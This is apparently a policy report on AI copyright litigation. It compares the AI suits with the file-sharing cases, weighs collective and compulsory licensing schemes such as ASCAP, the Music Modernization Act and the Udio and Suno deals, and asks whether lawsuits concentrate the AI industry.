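The Court did not consider vicarious liability, so that doctrine survives. To prove it, a copyright owner must show that the company could supervise the infringer and profited directly from the infringement. Cox had already defeated this claim in the appeals court, because its subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. A chatbot developer that charges a flat subscription could make the same argument. The argument would be less convincing from the developer of an image generator whose customers subscribe largely to make pictures of famous film characters.

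Courts are now working out what *Cox* means for AI outputs. In August 2026 Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal argued in a California court that Midjourney should not be allowed to use *Cox* to narrow their suit, because the decision still permits claims for intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The same month Perplexity argued that it cannot be liable for the automated answers its search engine gives to users' prompts, as Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports. A developer could combine the two defenses. If a court decided that the user makes the copy when a chatbot repeats an article, the publisher would have to prove secondary liability to hold the developer responsible, and *Cox* has made that much harder.

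*Cox* does not help developers in the same way when they are sued over training. Developers choose and copy the works themselves before any user is involved, so copyright owners can sue them as direct infringers.

### Whether people stopped sharing

From September 2003 the labels also sued individual users, about 35,000 of them by the time they ended the campaign in December 2008. Even the threat of these suits may have reduced file sharing. A survey of 40,000 people found that the number of music files shared fell 23 per cent, from 852 million in April 2003 to 655 million in June, when the labels had only announced that they were preparing to sue (CNN Money, 2003). Part of this drop may have been seasonal, since students leave their universities' fast connections in early summer.

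After the first suits, the share of online Americans who downloaded music fell by half, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Impact of Recording Industry Suits Against Music File Swappers* (2004). A fifth of those who continued said they downloaded less often because of the suits. These figures come from interviews, and some people may have been unwilling to admit to something that could get them sued.

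Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity* by observing what people did. They chose 2,056 users from 6,000 of the most active on Kazaa, balancing musical genres, and tracked the files those users shared during 2003 and 2004. Users shared fewer files after the legal threats, but a substantial selection of music remained available. Users with large collections reacted differently from those with small ones.

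The sample cannot show how casual users reacted. There was also no unaffected comparison group, because every user heard the same news, and users who moved from Kazaa to another network would look as if they had stopped sharing. These last two problems make it hard to say how far the threats reduced sharing overall, but they matter less to the finding that plenty of music was still available.

Sharing can fall sharply while most songs remain available, because a song disappears only if everyone offering it stops. If *n* people offer a song and each independently stops with probability *d*, the song disappears with probability *dⁿ*. If 90 per cent of users stop, a song that 50 people had offered has about a 0.5 per cent chance of disappearing, while a rare recording that only five people had offered has a 59 per cent chance. Suing users could therefore remove obscure music from a network much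 more easily than the hits that earned the labels most of their money.

*Lesson Spurned*, a study based on later Pew surveys, found that file-sharing networks had grown steadily more popular since their sharp decline in 2003. According to EFF, they carried 45 per cent of internet traffic by 2008, though that figure includes lawful uses of BitTorrent, such as distributing free software.

### Whether the suits drove investors away

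The suits may also have prevented lawful services from being built. For *Copyright and innovation*, the law professor Carrier (2012) interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice-presidents from technology companies, record labels and venture capital firms. Carrier concluded that the Napster ruling reduced innovation and turned digital music into a venture capital "wasteland".

The interviews give a plausible account of how this happened. One founder recalled being threatened with a suit that would cost $15 million to $20 million to defend, about as much as Napster's main round of venture funding. Another person called the suit against Hummer Winblad a "cautionary tale" for anyone with money to invest. Vague law made such threats more effective. A label official admitted to defending "the most aggressive interpretation" of the label's rights wherever the law was unclear, and expected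 content owners to win because they had more resources.

Critics objected that all the study's quotations are anonymous. In a reply with the same main title, *Copyright and Innovation* (2013), Carrier explains that every interviewee received the quotations to check. Twenty-eight confirmed them or suggested small changes, and the law review checked the other three people's words against recordings. These checks show that the interviewees said these things, but not that the lawsuit caused the fall in investment. They were speaking about ten years after the events, and some had lost companies to the labels. Most importantly, the technology bubble burst in 2000, and total US venture investment fell by about four fifths over the next three years. Digital music would probably have lost much of its funding even if Napster had won.

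Steven Marks, then general counsel of the Recording Industry Association of America, the labels' trade group, disputed that the lawsuits had stifled innovation. Venture capitalists had warned the Supreme Court that a ruling against Grokster would have a devastating effect on new products. Marks writes in *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth* that after Grokster lost, the media and entertainment sector's share of venture investment rose from 4.6 to 7.1 per cent, and that music companies raised more than $1 billion in 2011 and 2012. Carrier replies that the sector includes films, games, televisions and sports facilities, and that investment in 2011 does not disprove a lost decade after 2000. Carrier is right about the sector figures, which are too broad to show what happened to digital music.

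A better test would compare similar companies under different laws. Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, attempted this in *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (2011), using a ruling that favoured technology companies. In 2008 the Second Circuit held that the cable company Cablevision did not infringe copyright by offering customers a video recorder that stored recordings in its data centre instead of in their homes. The ruling reduced the legal risk for other American companies that stored customers' files remotely, while the law in Europe stayed the same. Lerner compared venture investment in cloud computing in the United States and Europe before and after the decision.

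Average quarterly investment rose about 41 per cent in the United States and 27 per cent in the European Union, according to a passage from the study quoted under Techdirt's *Study Shows How SOPA/PIPA Will Harm Investment In Key Innovations*. Lerner estimated that the ruling brought American cloud companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years.

The comparison helps to remove worldwide trends, such as cheaper computing. But the European figure rose only from $7.0 million to $8.9 million a quarter, and one more small deal each quarter could account for the entire increase. The ruling also came weeks before the financial crisis of September 2008, which may have affected investors differently in the two places.

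The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, commissioned and funded the study, as Lerner disclosed on its first page. The group's members included Google and Microsoft (IP-Watch, *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment*, 2011), which were both selling cloud services. The funding does not invalidate the result, but the sponsor had a clear interest in it, much as Marks's employer had in the opposite one.

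Based on both studies, copyright risk probably affects where investors put their money, but neither study reliably estimates how much investment the Napster and Grokster suits prevented.

### Licensed services on the labels' terms

Lawful digital music eventually grew. By 2013 there were more than 500 licensed services worldwide, ten times as many as a decade earlier, and annual US revenue from digital music had passed $4 billion, up from less than $200 million nine years before. Marks sees this as proof that suing infringers and licensing others "enabled" investment. But the suits had not restored the labels' old income. Digital services supplied almost 60 per cent of the labels' US revenue, which implies a total of about $7 billion, half of what the industry had earned in 1999.

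The lawsuits had given the labels great power over which services could exist. A service that wanted their recordings had to negotiate with each major label, because blanket licences covered other rights, such as those in the underlying songs. One of Carrier's interviewees offered the labels a blank cheque and still could not get a deal. Another had built a service that could block nearly 100 per cent of the files the labels objected to, and received an ultimatum to remove all their music. Companies that obtained licences complained of large advance payments and of royalties that rose as soon as the companies became profitable.

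Carrier's interviewees thought a Napster victory would have forced the two sides to agree on a licensed service much earlier. Marks asks why Napster would have paid for licences it no longer needed. In February 2001 Napster did offer the labels $1 billion over five years, but only after the appeals court had ruled against it, so the offer is weak evidence of what it would have paid after winning. A Napster victory would at least have lowered the price of a licence, because the labels would have had to compete with a free and lawful service.

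### How far the comparison holds for frontier developers

AI developers are much like MP3.com in that they make the copies themselves. MP3.com also bought discs lawfully, copied them onto its own servers and claimed fair use. But its customers heard the original recordings in full, whereas users of the models in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* did not receive the original books, so *MP3.com* is a poor guide to whether training is fair use. It is more useful for predicting what happens after a developer loses. Like Anthropic, MP3.com settled within months of the ruling against it, for far less than the theoretical maximum damages.

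Lawsuits are unlikely to close frontier AI developers as they closed file-sharing companies. Anthropic's settlement was a hundred times Napster's $15 million funding round. Plaintiffs have less reason to sue investors when the developer can pay. The fear that Carrier's interviewees described should therefore be weaker among investors in the largest AI companies than among those who back start-ups.

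Unlicensed training would also be harder to continue underground than file sharing was. File sharing survived because anybody with a home computer could take part, and courts could not reach them all. Training a frontier model takes large data centres of specialised chips, so it could not move to home computers after a court ordered a company to stop.

Models with published weights are an exception. Like Grokster's software, they keep working on other people's computers after the developer loses in court. A judge could order Meta to stop distributing a Llama model, but could not retrieve the copies that people had already downloaded.

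Copyright owners also have less bargaining power over AI developers than the labels had over music services. Listeners would quickly notice if a service lacked Universal's catalog, so each major label could block a service or demand a high price. A language model trained without one publisher's books would be almost as good. The publisher can threaten to seek damages for past copying, but refusing to license its books gives it little leverage if the developer is willing to leave them out. News publishers have more leverage because chatbots also look up their latest articles.

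Internal messages matter almost as much in AI cases as they did in file-sharing cases. StreamCast lost largely because of what its executives had written, and similar messages from an AI company could prove the intent that *Cox* now requires for claims over users' outputs. Filters also matter in both kinds of case, since the Supreme Court held the lack of them against Grokster and Alsup counted Anthropic's filters in its favour.

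Engineers will probably also keep designing around the rulings. After *Napster*, they built systems that kept the company from knowing what its users copied. An AI developer could similarly keep fewer records, but under *Bartz* it can also buy and scan books without the copyright holders' permission. File-sharing companies had no such alternative, because they needed a licence to give users the labels' music, and the labels could refuse.

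## From lawsuits to collective licences

The record labels licensed digital music services one at a time and could refuse any of them. Songwriters had started licensing collectively decades earlier. They sell radio stations, bars and restaurants a collective licence, which covers many owners' works and is granted and priced through one organisation. Several copyright disputes over new technology have led to such a licence, and some authors, publishers and economists want the AI lawsuits to lead to one too. A licence that covered most training data would come closer to governing training than a damages award does, because developers would know in advance what they could copy and at what price.

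### How a collective licence works

Copyright owners join a collecting society by authorising it to license particular uses of their works, such as public performances of their songs. Some societies require exclusive rights, while others let members also license those uses themselves. The society sells a blanket licence, which covers everything in its catalogue for a fixed period, however often the customer uses each work. A radio station then doesn't have to find the writers of every song it plays, and a songwriter doesn't have to monitor thousands of stations.

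The price of a collective licence is usually a share of the customer's revenue or a fixed fee based on the size of the business. Societies often negotiate it with a trade association for a whole class of customers. In many countries, a court or tribunal sets the price if the two sides cannot agree.

The society deducts its costs and divides the rest according to some measure of use. An owner whose works account for a share *s* of the measured use receives (1 − *c*) × *F* × *s* a year, where *F* is the total customers pay each year and *c* is the fraction the society keeps. With fees of $100 million and costs of 10 per cent, an owner responsible for one performance in every million earns $90 a year.

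No collecting society represents every copyright owner, so if its licence covers only members, owners who never joined can still sue the customer. The Nordic countries have dealt with this since the 1960s through extended collective licensing, in which a society that represents enough owners in a field can also license the works of outsiders. The outsiders are entitled to payment and can usually opt out. A compulsory licence goes further, because the law lets anybody use the work at a set price and the owner cannot refuse.

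Collective licences raise antitrust questions because a collecting society sets one price for sellers who would otherwise compete. If a hundred publishers privately agreed on what to charge developers, a court would normally treat that as price-fixing. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to treat the music industry's blanket licence as automatically illegal, because no single songwriter could offer immediate access to a whole catalogue. Judges have to weigh that benefit against any harm to competition.

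That harm could be larger for AI training than for radio. Suppose a developer would lose $1 million in value by leaving out any one of a hundred publishers, because a model can learn much the same things from the others' books, but would lose $1 billion by leaving out all of them. If the publishers bargain separately, each can charge at most $1 million, or $100 million in total. Together they can charge up to $1 billion. That difference is a strong reason for publishers to organise and for competition authorities to watch them.

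*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) gives an economic argument for letting creators bargain together. In the model, a dominant AI company underpays creators even when they have strong rights and can make deals easily. It underpays the most original creators most, because it prefers data representative of what everyone else produces. An intermediary that negotiates for all creators and pays each according to their contribution restores the incentive to do good work. This result assumes that the intermediary has full information and serves its members faithfully, so the paper offers it as a benchmark and a first step towards a policy.

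### ASCAP and BMI

Songwriters and publishers founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) in 1914, when restaurants and hotels were playing their music without paying. One of the founders, the composer Victor Herbert, sued a New York restaurant called Shanley's. In 1917 the Supreme Court ruled for Herbert, although diners paid no separate charge for the music. ASCAP could then offer venues licences and sue those that refused to buy one. It still sues bars that refuse.

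Radio brought in much larger customers. When ASCAP tried to raise its fees steeply, broadcasters set up a rival, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), in 1939. For most of 1941 they kept ASCAP's songs off the air and played BMI's songs and out-of-copyright tunes instead, until ASCAP accepted much less than it had demanded. AI developers could hold out against a collective's fees in the same way if they found enough good training data elsewhere.

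The Justice Department brought antitrust cases against both organisations, and in 1941 each accepted a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court enforces. The decrees, since amended, are still in force and require ASCAP and BMI to license any customer that asks, treat similar customers alike and let members make direct deals as well. If they can't agree on a price with a customer, a federal judge in New York sets it. Unlike the labels, ASCAP and BMI therefore can't keep a new service out of the market.

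Songwriters and publishers gave up some control in return. Several large publishers tried to keep their songs in ASCAP for radio while withdrawing them from online services such as Pandora, which they hoped to charge more. The judge supervising the decree held in 2013 that ASCAP still had to license its whole catalogue to Pandora. The Second Circuit agreed in 2015 and upheld a rate of 1.85 per cent of Pandora's revenue.

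This arrangement passes most of the tests for governing an industry by lawsuit. The rule is clear, it covers customers that nobody has sued, and a judge can set the price. But it required a Supreme Court ruling that venues needed permission, and then a government antitrust case to stop the owners from abusing their position. The AI lawsuits have produced no comparable ruling or antitrust case.

### The Google Books settlement

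Google began scanning library books in 2004 without asking their authors, and the Authors Guild and several publishers sued the next year. In 2008 the two sides proposed a class settlement that went far beyond the original dispute and would include copyright owners by default. Google would pay $125 million, including at least $60 per book to the copyright owners of books it had already scanned. It could then sell access to entire out-of-print books, keeping 37 per cent of the revenue and passing the rest to a new registry that would pay the owners.

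Judge Denny Chin rejected a revised settlement in March 2011. The suit concerned scanning books and displaying short extracts, but the settlement would have let Google sell whole books. It would also have given Google control over orphan works, which are books whose owners nobody can find. A competitor could have obtained the same rights only by copying the books, waiting to be sued in a class action and then settling. Chin thought Congress should decide what to do about orphan works. He noted that about 6,800 class members had opted out, and suggested that an opt-in settlement would remove many objections.

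The two sides never agreed on an opt-in settlement, which could not have covered orphan works because nobody could sign for them. The publishers made a private deal with Google in 2012. The authors continued the suit and lost when Chin ruled for Google on fair use in 2013 and the Second Circuit affirmed in 2015. Authors who would have received at least $60 a book received nothing from the suit. Copyright owners in the AI cases could also receive nothing if they hold out for a better licence and then lose on fair use.

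Anthropic's settlement in *Bartz* avoids Chin's main objection because it covers only past copying, which probably helped it win approval. In a class action, a court can approve payments to hundreds of thousands of owners for what a developer has already done, but it is much less likely to license future training on behalf of owners who never answered a notice. Licensing their works would require each owner's consent or an act of Congress.

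### Spotify and the Music Modernization Act

Congress passed such a law for music streaming after suits against Spotify. Songwriters have had to accept a compulsory licence since 1909. Once an authorised recording of a song is on sale, anyone can make another by notifying the song's owner and paying a fee set by the government. Streaming services could use the same system, but they had to license each song separately. Spotify offered tens of millions of tracks without a complete list of who had written them, and it streamed many without a valid licence.

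Songwriters brought class actions against Spotify, which agreed to settle them for about $43 million. On 29 December 2017 the music publisher Wixen sued Spotify for at least $1.6 billion. Wixen was hurrying because a bill introduced in Congress that month would limit damages in suits filed from 1 January 2018.

That bill became part of the Music Modernization Act of October 2018, which replaced the song-by-song notices with a blanket licence. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit, has run the licence since January 2021 and keeps a public database of who owns which songs. Streaming services pay the collective's running costs as well as the royalties, at a rate set by the Copyright Royalty Board. A service that had tried in good faith to find the owners, and paid the royalties it owed them, no longer faced statutory damages for past unlicensed use in suits filed after the deadline.

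The law also covers owners who have not come forward. In February 2021 the services handed over $424 million in past royalties that they could not match to an owner. The collective must hold unclaimed money for at least three years. It can then distribute what remains to known owners in proportion to their market share, so the biggest publishers can profit when a songwriter fails to register.

Spotify had strong reasons to accept this bargain. It couldn't run a streaming service without the songs, it had no plausible fair use defence for playing them in full, and it faced damages that could have ruined it. AI developers are in a stronger position, because they can leave out most individual owners' works and have won the first rulings on training language models. Unless an appeals court disagrees, a developer that accepts a similar law may pay for permission it doesn't need.

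### The record labels' deals with Udio and Suno

Among the AI suits, those over music have gone furthest towards licensing. In June 2024, the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, which generate complete songs from written prompts. Warner has since settled with both, Universal has settled only with Udio, and Sony was still suing both when it filed its latest complaints in July and September 2026.

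Universal Music Group and Udio settled in October 2025 and agreed to launch a subscription service trained on licensed music. They announced that Udio's existing product would stay available inside a "walled garden" until the new service opened, with filters and with fingerprinting, a technique that identifies recordings by their sound. Newsday reported that users could remix songs in ways the artists permitted but couldn't download the results. Bloomberg's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025) reported that artists would receive money from both the settlement and the new licences.

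Three weeks later, Warner signed a deal with Udio covering both its recordings and its music publishing business, according to Bloomberg's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, signed in January 2026, and the publisher Kobalt signed in April, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio's licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck* (2026). In April, Udio still expected to open the new service later that year.

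The ban on downloads may matter to musicians as much as the fees. Music Business Worldwide's opinion piece *The settlement between Universal and Udio is a win for musicians everywhere* welcomed the ban because people had been flooding streaming platforms with generated songs. The streaming service Deezer had recently reported that these songs made up 28 per cent of its daily uploads. By July 2026 they made up more than half, according to a Deezer report that the labels cite in court. Universal's contract with Udio gives it some protection from this market dilution, but only from Udio's users.

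#### Suno's new models

In its November 2025 settlement with Warner, Suno agreed to launch licensed models in 2026, withdraw its existing ones, and limit downloads to paid accounts, with a monthly cap, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes 'landmark' deal with Suno*. Suno also bought Warner's concert-listings business, Songkick.

Suno launched the new models, called v6, on 9 September 2026 with Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe. It announced that it would retire the old ones the same day, as Stassen reported in *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company had trained v6 from scratch on licensed data and user data, with nothing from Universal or Sony. The user data records which of two versions of a song people preferred. Warner therefore got Suno to retire its disputed models without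 a court order. Suno could agree to this because it had licensed partners and time to build a replacement.

It is difficult to check what went into that replacement because Suno has not said which catalogues it used or how much material they supplied (The Next Web, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, 2026). Neither Suno nor Warner disclosed whether artists could keep their songs out of the training data (Boisvert, *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*, 2026). Artists can reportedly choose whether to take part in a planned product that lets users play with their recordings, but that decision is separate from training.

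#### The labels that still sue

Nine days after the launch, Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno, over 60,202 recordings. They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, Campbell reported in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026). Their first suit named only 560 recordings as examples, because Suno would not say what it had trained on. The labels identified the others after they got access to the training data in discovery, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). If every recording qualified for the maximum statutory damages, Suno could owe $84 million in the first suit and a further $9 billion in the second.

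In its answer to the labels' second lawsuit, Suno admits that it took training audio from YouTube. It pleads fair use and copyright misuse, a defence against owners who use their rights to restrain competition (PayAuthors, *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit*, 2026). On 30 October it asked the judge to pause this case until he rules on fair use in the first. Motions for that ruling aren't due until 22 June 2027, three years after the labels first sued (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026).

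Sony has done much the same to Udio. After a judge refused to let Sony expand its original case, the company filed another suit in July 2026 over about 30,000 tracks, according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again*.

In most of these deals, each major label negotiates for its own catalogue and can refuse, so they are not collective licences in the strict sense. Merlin comes closer, since it bargains for many independent companies. Traditional collecting societies have gone to court instead. Stassen reports that Germany's GEMA won a case against Suno in Munich on 31 July 2026, and that Denmark's Koda and Canada's SOCAN have also sued Suno. Some owners don't want a deal. Round Hill Music, a publisher, sued Suno in August for damages it says could exceed $1 billion and has said it does not intend to settle.

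Musicians are also fighting the labels over the proceeds. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner for licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*. Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit* reports that Warner has asked the court to dismiss the case. Whatever the court decides, the dispute shows that Dai and colleagues' assumption of a faithful intermediary is a strong one, because a label that holds the copyright can sell a licence before the people who made the recording know about it.

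### Licences for text

Many collective licences for text cover much less than training a frontier model. The Copyright Clearance Center, an American organisation that licenses companies to copy journal articles and other publications, added AI uses to its main licence in 2024. A drug company can now put licensed articles into an AI tool for its own staff, but a developer cannot use that licence to train a public chatbot. In 2025 the centre announced a separate licence for training AI systems that people outside the licensed company will use.

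Another American project, the RSL Collective, launched in September 2025, modelled on ASCAP. Websites that join can post their terms in a form that crawlers can read, and the collective negotiates on their behalf. The scheme depends on developers choosing to obey the terms, so the question of whether they need permission remains.

In April 2025, Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency and the bodies that represent authors and publishers announced plans for a licence to train generative AI. It is meant for works whose owners cannot easily negotiate alone. In Germany, the authors' and publishers' society VG Wort has moved to license AI uses inside companies. Spain's government went further in November 2024 and proposed extended collective licences for AI training, but it withdrew the plan two months later after many creators objected.

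A developer that bought every voluntary licence on offer would still lack permission from owners who had not joined, and would be paying for something that a rival relying on fair use took for free. The same problems limit the federal government's proposal. Jurcys and Fenwick report that the White House's recommendations to Congress of 20 March 2026 endorsed the view that training is fair use, left the question to the courts and suggested exploring voluntary licensing to pay creators.

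Congress could help by protecting publishers from antitrust suits when they negotiate a price collectively. But developers would still not have to negotiate. In its 2025 draft report, the Copyright Office also preferred to let voluntary licensing develop, and would consider extended collective licensing only where the market failed.

### Dividing an annual pool

Suppose developers together pay $1 billion a year to train on ten million books, and the collecting society spends 10 per cent of it on running costs, leaving $900 million. The society could divide this equally among the books or according to how much each is used. The table assumes that the most-used 1 per cent of books account for half of all use.

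| Method | Each of the top 100,000 books | Each of the other 9.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $90 | $90 |
| Shares by use | $4,500 | about $45 |

If authors split the money equally with their publishers, most would get $45 a year for each book under the first method and about $23 under the second. Anthropic's settlement averaged $3,109 a work before fees, as much as this pool would pay in nearly 35 years of equal shares. Developers would have to contribute about $34.5 billion a year to match that sum per work annually. The payments are small because the pool covers so many works. If it covered ten billion web pages instead, the payment for each would be nine cents, less than it would cost to send.

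Payment by use also requires a definition of use. A radio station either plays a song or doesn't, but a developer may train on every book in its collection, and the model draws on all of them in ways that are hard to observe. The society could count words, which would favour long novels over poems. It could count how often a chatbot looks up each book, which would favour reference works and ignore what the model learned in training.

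Paying for each book's contribution to the model sounds fairer, but that contribution is harder to define. Suppose a model is trained on two similar gardening guides and one book about a rare language. Either guide alone would add $100 to the model's value, but the second would add nothing more. The language book adds $60. If the society pays for each book the value the model would lose without it, the guides earn nothing, because removing one still leaves the other. Of the $160 in value the books add, $100 is then paid to nobody.

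The Shapley value solves this by averaging each book's contribution over every order in which the developer could have added the books. Each guide comes before the other in half of the orders, so it earns $50, and the language book still earns $60. Dai and colleagues use weights based on a related method to reward original work. Three books can be added in only six orders, but with ten million books nobody could test every order. A society would have to estimate contributions, probably using data from the developers, and owners would have good reason to dispute any estimate that reduced their payment.

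The music industry at least starts with detailed records of who owns and contributed to each piece of music. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) observes that the industry built a large economy around identifying these people. Most blog posts and forum comments have no such records.

### The case for a compulsory licence

A compulsory licence would let any developer train on any published work for a set fee. It would cover absent owners, end most disputes about permission and spare developers from negotiating with millions of people. A small developer could get the same works on the same terms as a large one.

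Congress had a similar aim in 1909, when it created the compulsory licence for songs. The new technology was the player piano, and a manufacturer called Aeolian had signed exclusive contracts with many music publishers. Congress feared a monopoly, so once a song's owner had let one manufacturer use it, any other could use it for two cents a copy. In December 2025 a committee set up by India's government proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could train on lawfully accessed works without asking permission, and would pay royalties to a central body.

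Authors object that a compulsory licence would take away their right to refuse. A novelist who thinks that AI is ruining the profession would still have to let developers train on her books, for perhaps $23 a year. Owners with bargaining power would lose money and the ability to negotiate other terms. Universal and Warner obtained limits on downloads because they could withhold their catalogues. Under a compulsory licence they could not do so, and they would lose those limits unless the law included similar ones. Authors also have reason to distrust a price set by politicians. The two-cent rate for songs stayed the same until 1978, by which time inflation had destroyed most of its value.

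Developers object to paying for training that courts may find lawful. Jurcys and Fenwick also quote a practical objection from President Trump, who said in 2025 that paying for every article and book is "not doable". A single fee to one body would largely remove this problem, because developers would not have to find each owner. But a levy on revenue could be unfair to a company that trained its model mostly on code or on data it generated itself, and it would collect little from developers that give their models away. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, dissented from the committee's proposal.

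Treaties could also be an obstacle to a compulsory licence. The Berne Convention, which most countries have joined, lets its members limit the right to copy only in special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation. The more licences owners sell for training, the easier it becomes to argue that such sales are normal exploitation and that a compulsory licence would conflict with them.

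Congress may find it easier to reach a compromise before the appeals courts decide whether training is fair use. After a clear ruling, the winning side would have little reason to compromise, whether that meant developers paying a fee or copyright owners giving up the right to refuse permission.

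## Whether litigation concentrates the industry

A compulsory licence would charge small and large developers on the same terms. Lawsuits and private deals promise nothing of the kind, and some critics think they will leave frontier AI to the companies that are already rich. Their argument has four steps:

1. Copyright suits raise the cost of training, through damages, legal fees and the licences that companies buy to avoid a suit.
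2. Most of that cost is the same for a company of any size, so it weighs more on small ones.
3. A new developer cannot avoid the cost, because it needs the same works as everyone else.
4. Data, rather than computing power or talent, therefore decides who can build a frontier model.

If all of this is right, authors who win in court will protect Google and OpenAI from competition. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement shows that the suits can be expensive, but the rest of the argument is much less certain.

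### Who makes the argument

Carrier, the law professor who interviewed the music entrepreneurs, makes the fullest version of this argument with Slater in *Worried About AI Monopoly?* (2025). The paper starts with the difficulty of finding whom to pay. No register lists every protected work and its owner. Most books still in copyright are out of print, and old publishing contracts often leave it unclear whether the author or the publisher controls training. Reddit users own the rights to their comments. Large companies can best afford to sort this out, and some of them have the least need to. Meta's and Google's terms of service let them train on what people post to Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, each of which has more than a billion users. Google has also spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million books.

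The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which opposed the file-sharing suits, has made the same case since early 2025. EFF argues that if developers had to license their training data, only companies that already own large amounts of data, or can afford to buy access to it, could compete. EFF is a non-profit with more than 30,000 members and doesn't sell AI models. But it wrote its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) with Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, many of whose partners develop or provide generative AI. The Chamber had earlier asked President Trump to have the government oppose large class actions against AI companies and "heavily compounded" statutory damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025).

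The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that paid for Lerner's study of cloud computing, makes a narrower claim in *AI and Copyrights* (2026). It warns that licence fees could delay or restrict AI development, and argues that copyright should not shield incumbent rights holders from competition. CCIA's members include Google, Amazon and Meta, all of them defendants. Their opposition is weak evidence against the concentration argument, which predicts that licensing would protect these companies. But they may fear damages for past copying more than they value weaker rivals.

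The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the OpenAI cases in September, also warns that only the largest technology companies "might have the capital" to pay for licences, and that the fees would mostly subsidise old media companies. But the government's stated interest is American dominance in AI, which a few very large companies could also deliver, and the filing supports OpenAI, which is already well established.

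Opponents of monopoly disagree about which side to support. *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus* (Albanese, 2026) counts 26 outside briefs for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and eight for neither. Hendrix lists the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz among the plaintiffs' supporters. Engine Advocacy, which lobbies for start-ups, supports OpenAI, as do the image-generation company Midjourney, the video-generation company Runway and the investment firm Khosla Ventures. Some smaller AI companies evidently expect a licensing rule to hurt them. But Midjourney is a defendant in suits of its own, and Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI.

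### Lump sums and royalties

How much a payment harms competition depends on its form as well as its size. A lump sum of $1.5 billion is 7.5 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year, but 30 times a year's revenue for one that earns $50 million. A royalty of 3 per cent of revenue would take the same share from both.

| Payment | Developer earning $20 billion | Developer earning $50 million |
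|---|---|---|
| Lump sum of $1.5 billion | 7.5 per cent of one year's revenue | 30 years' revenue |
| Royalty of 3 per cent | $600 million a year | $1.5 million a year |

The lump sum costs the large developer about four weeks' revenue and bankrupts the small one. The royalty takes the same share of revenue from both. After two and a half years, the large developer's royalty payments pass the $1.5 billion lump sum. Copyright owners could therefore collect more in total from a royalty while driving fewer companies out of the industry.

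Even a royalty can hurt a small company, because it is charged on revenue rather than profit. If the developer with $50 million in revenue spends $49 million, a 3 per cent royalty costs it $1.5 million and turns its $1 million profit into a loss. Copyright owners may also demand a minimum payment, as record labels demanded large advances from music services. A minimum of $10 million would take 20 per cent of the small developer's revenue and 0.05 per cent of the large one's.

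Legal fees are the cost most like a lump sum. One founder told Carrier that a suit might cost $15 million to defend, which is 30 per cent of the small developer's annual revenue but a negligible share of the large developer's.

Statutory damages are different because they grow with the number of works copied. At Anthropic's average of $3,109 a work, a start-up that copied a thousand books would owe about $3 million, compared with Anthropic's $1.5 billion. The concentration argument therefore doesn't hold for companies that build narrow tools from small collections. It is stronger for a company trying to build a frontier model, which wants much the same library as Anthropic and would owe similar damages for copying it whether it earned $50 million or $20 billion.

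Licences have a similar problem. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) collected 78 deals from public announcements, company filings and press reports, and none of the main pricing methods they describe is a share of the buyer's revenue. For example, HarperCollins charged $5,000 a book, Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, and OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years.

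OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for its own software. A new developer without a popular product cannot pay that way, and a publisher that builds its systems on OpenAI's software will find it costly to switch. However, most of the licences are non-exclusive, so the publisher can also sell the same archive to a new developer. Exclusive licences would threaten competition much more, because the first buyer could keep the archive from everyone else.

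### The closure of Ross

Ross, a legal search start-up, is the clearest example of a small AI company that closed after a copyright suit. Thomson Reuters sued it in May 2020, and Brinsa recounts that Ross shut its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the suit. No court rejected Ross's fair use defence until the trial judge did so in 2025, by which time Thomson Reuters had been free of its rival for about four years. Ross would still have had no customers if it had won its appeal in September 2026.

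EFF uses Ross as its main example of copyright removing a competitor. Cheaper licences would not have saved Ross, because it asked Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, for a licence and was refused by a company that did not want to supply a competitor. Other copyright owners with AI products may have the same motive. EFF notes that Getty Images introduced an image generator trained on its own library shortly after suing the company behind Stable Diffusion. A novelist has no competing AI product and earns more if many developers buy licences.

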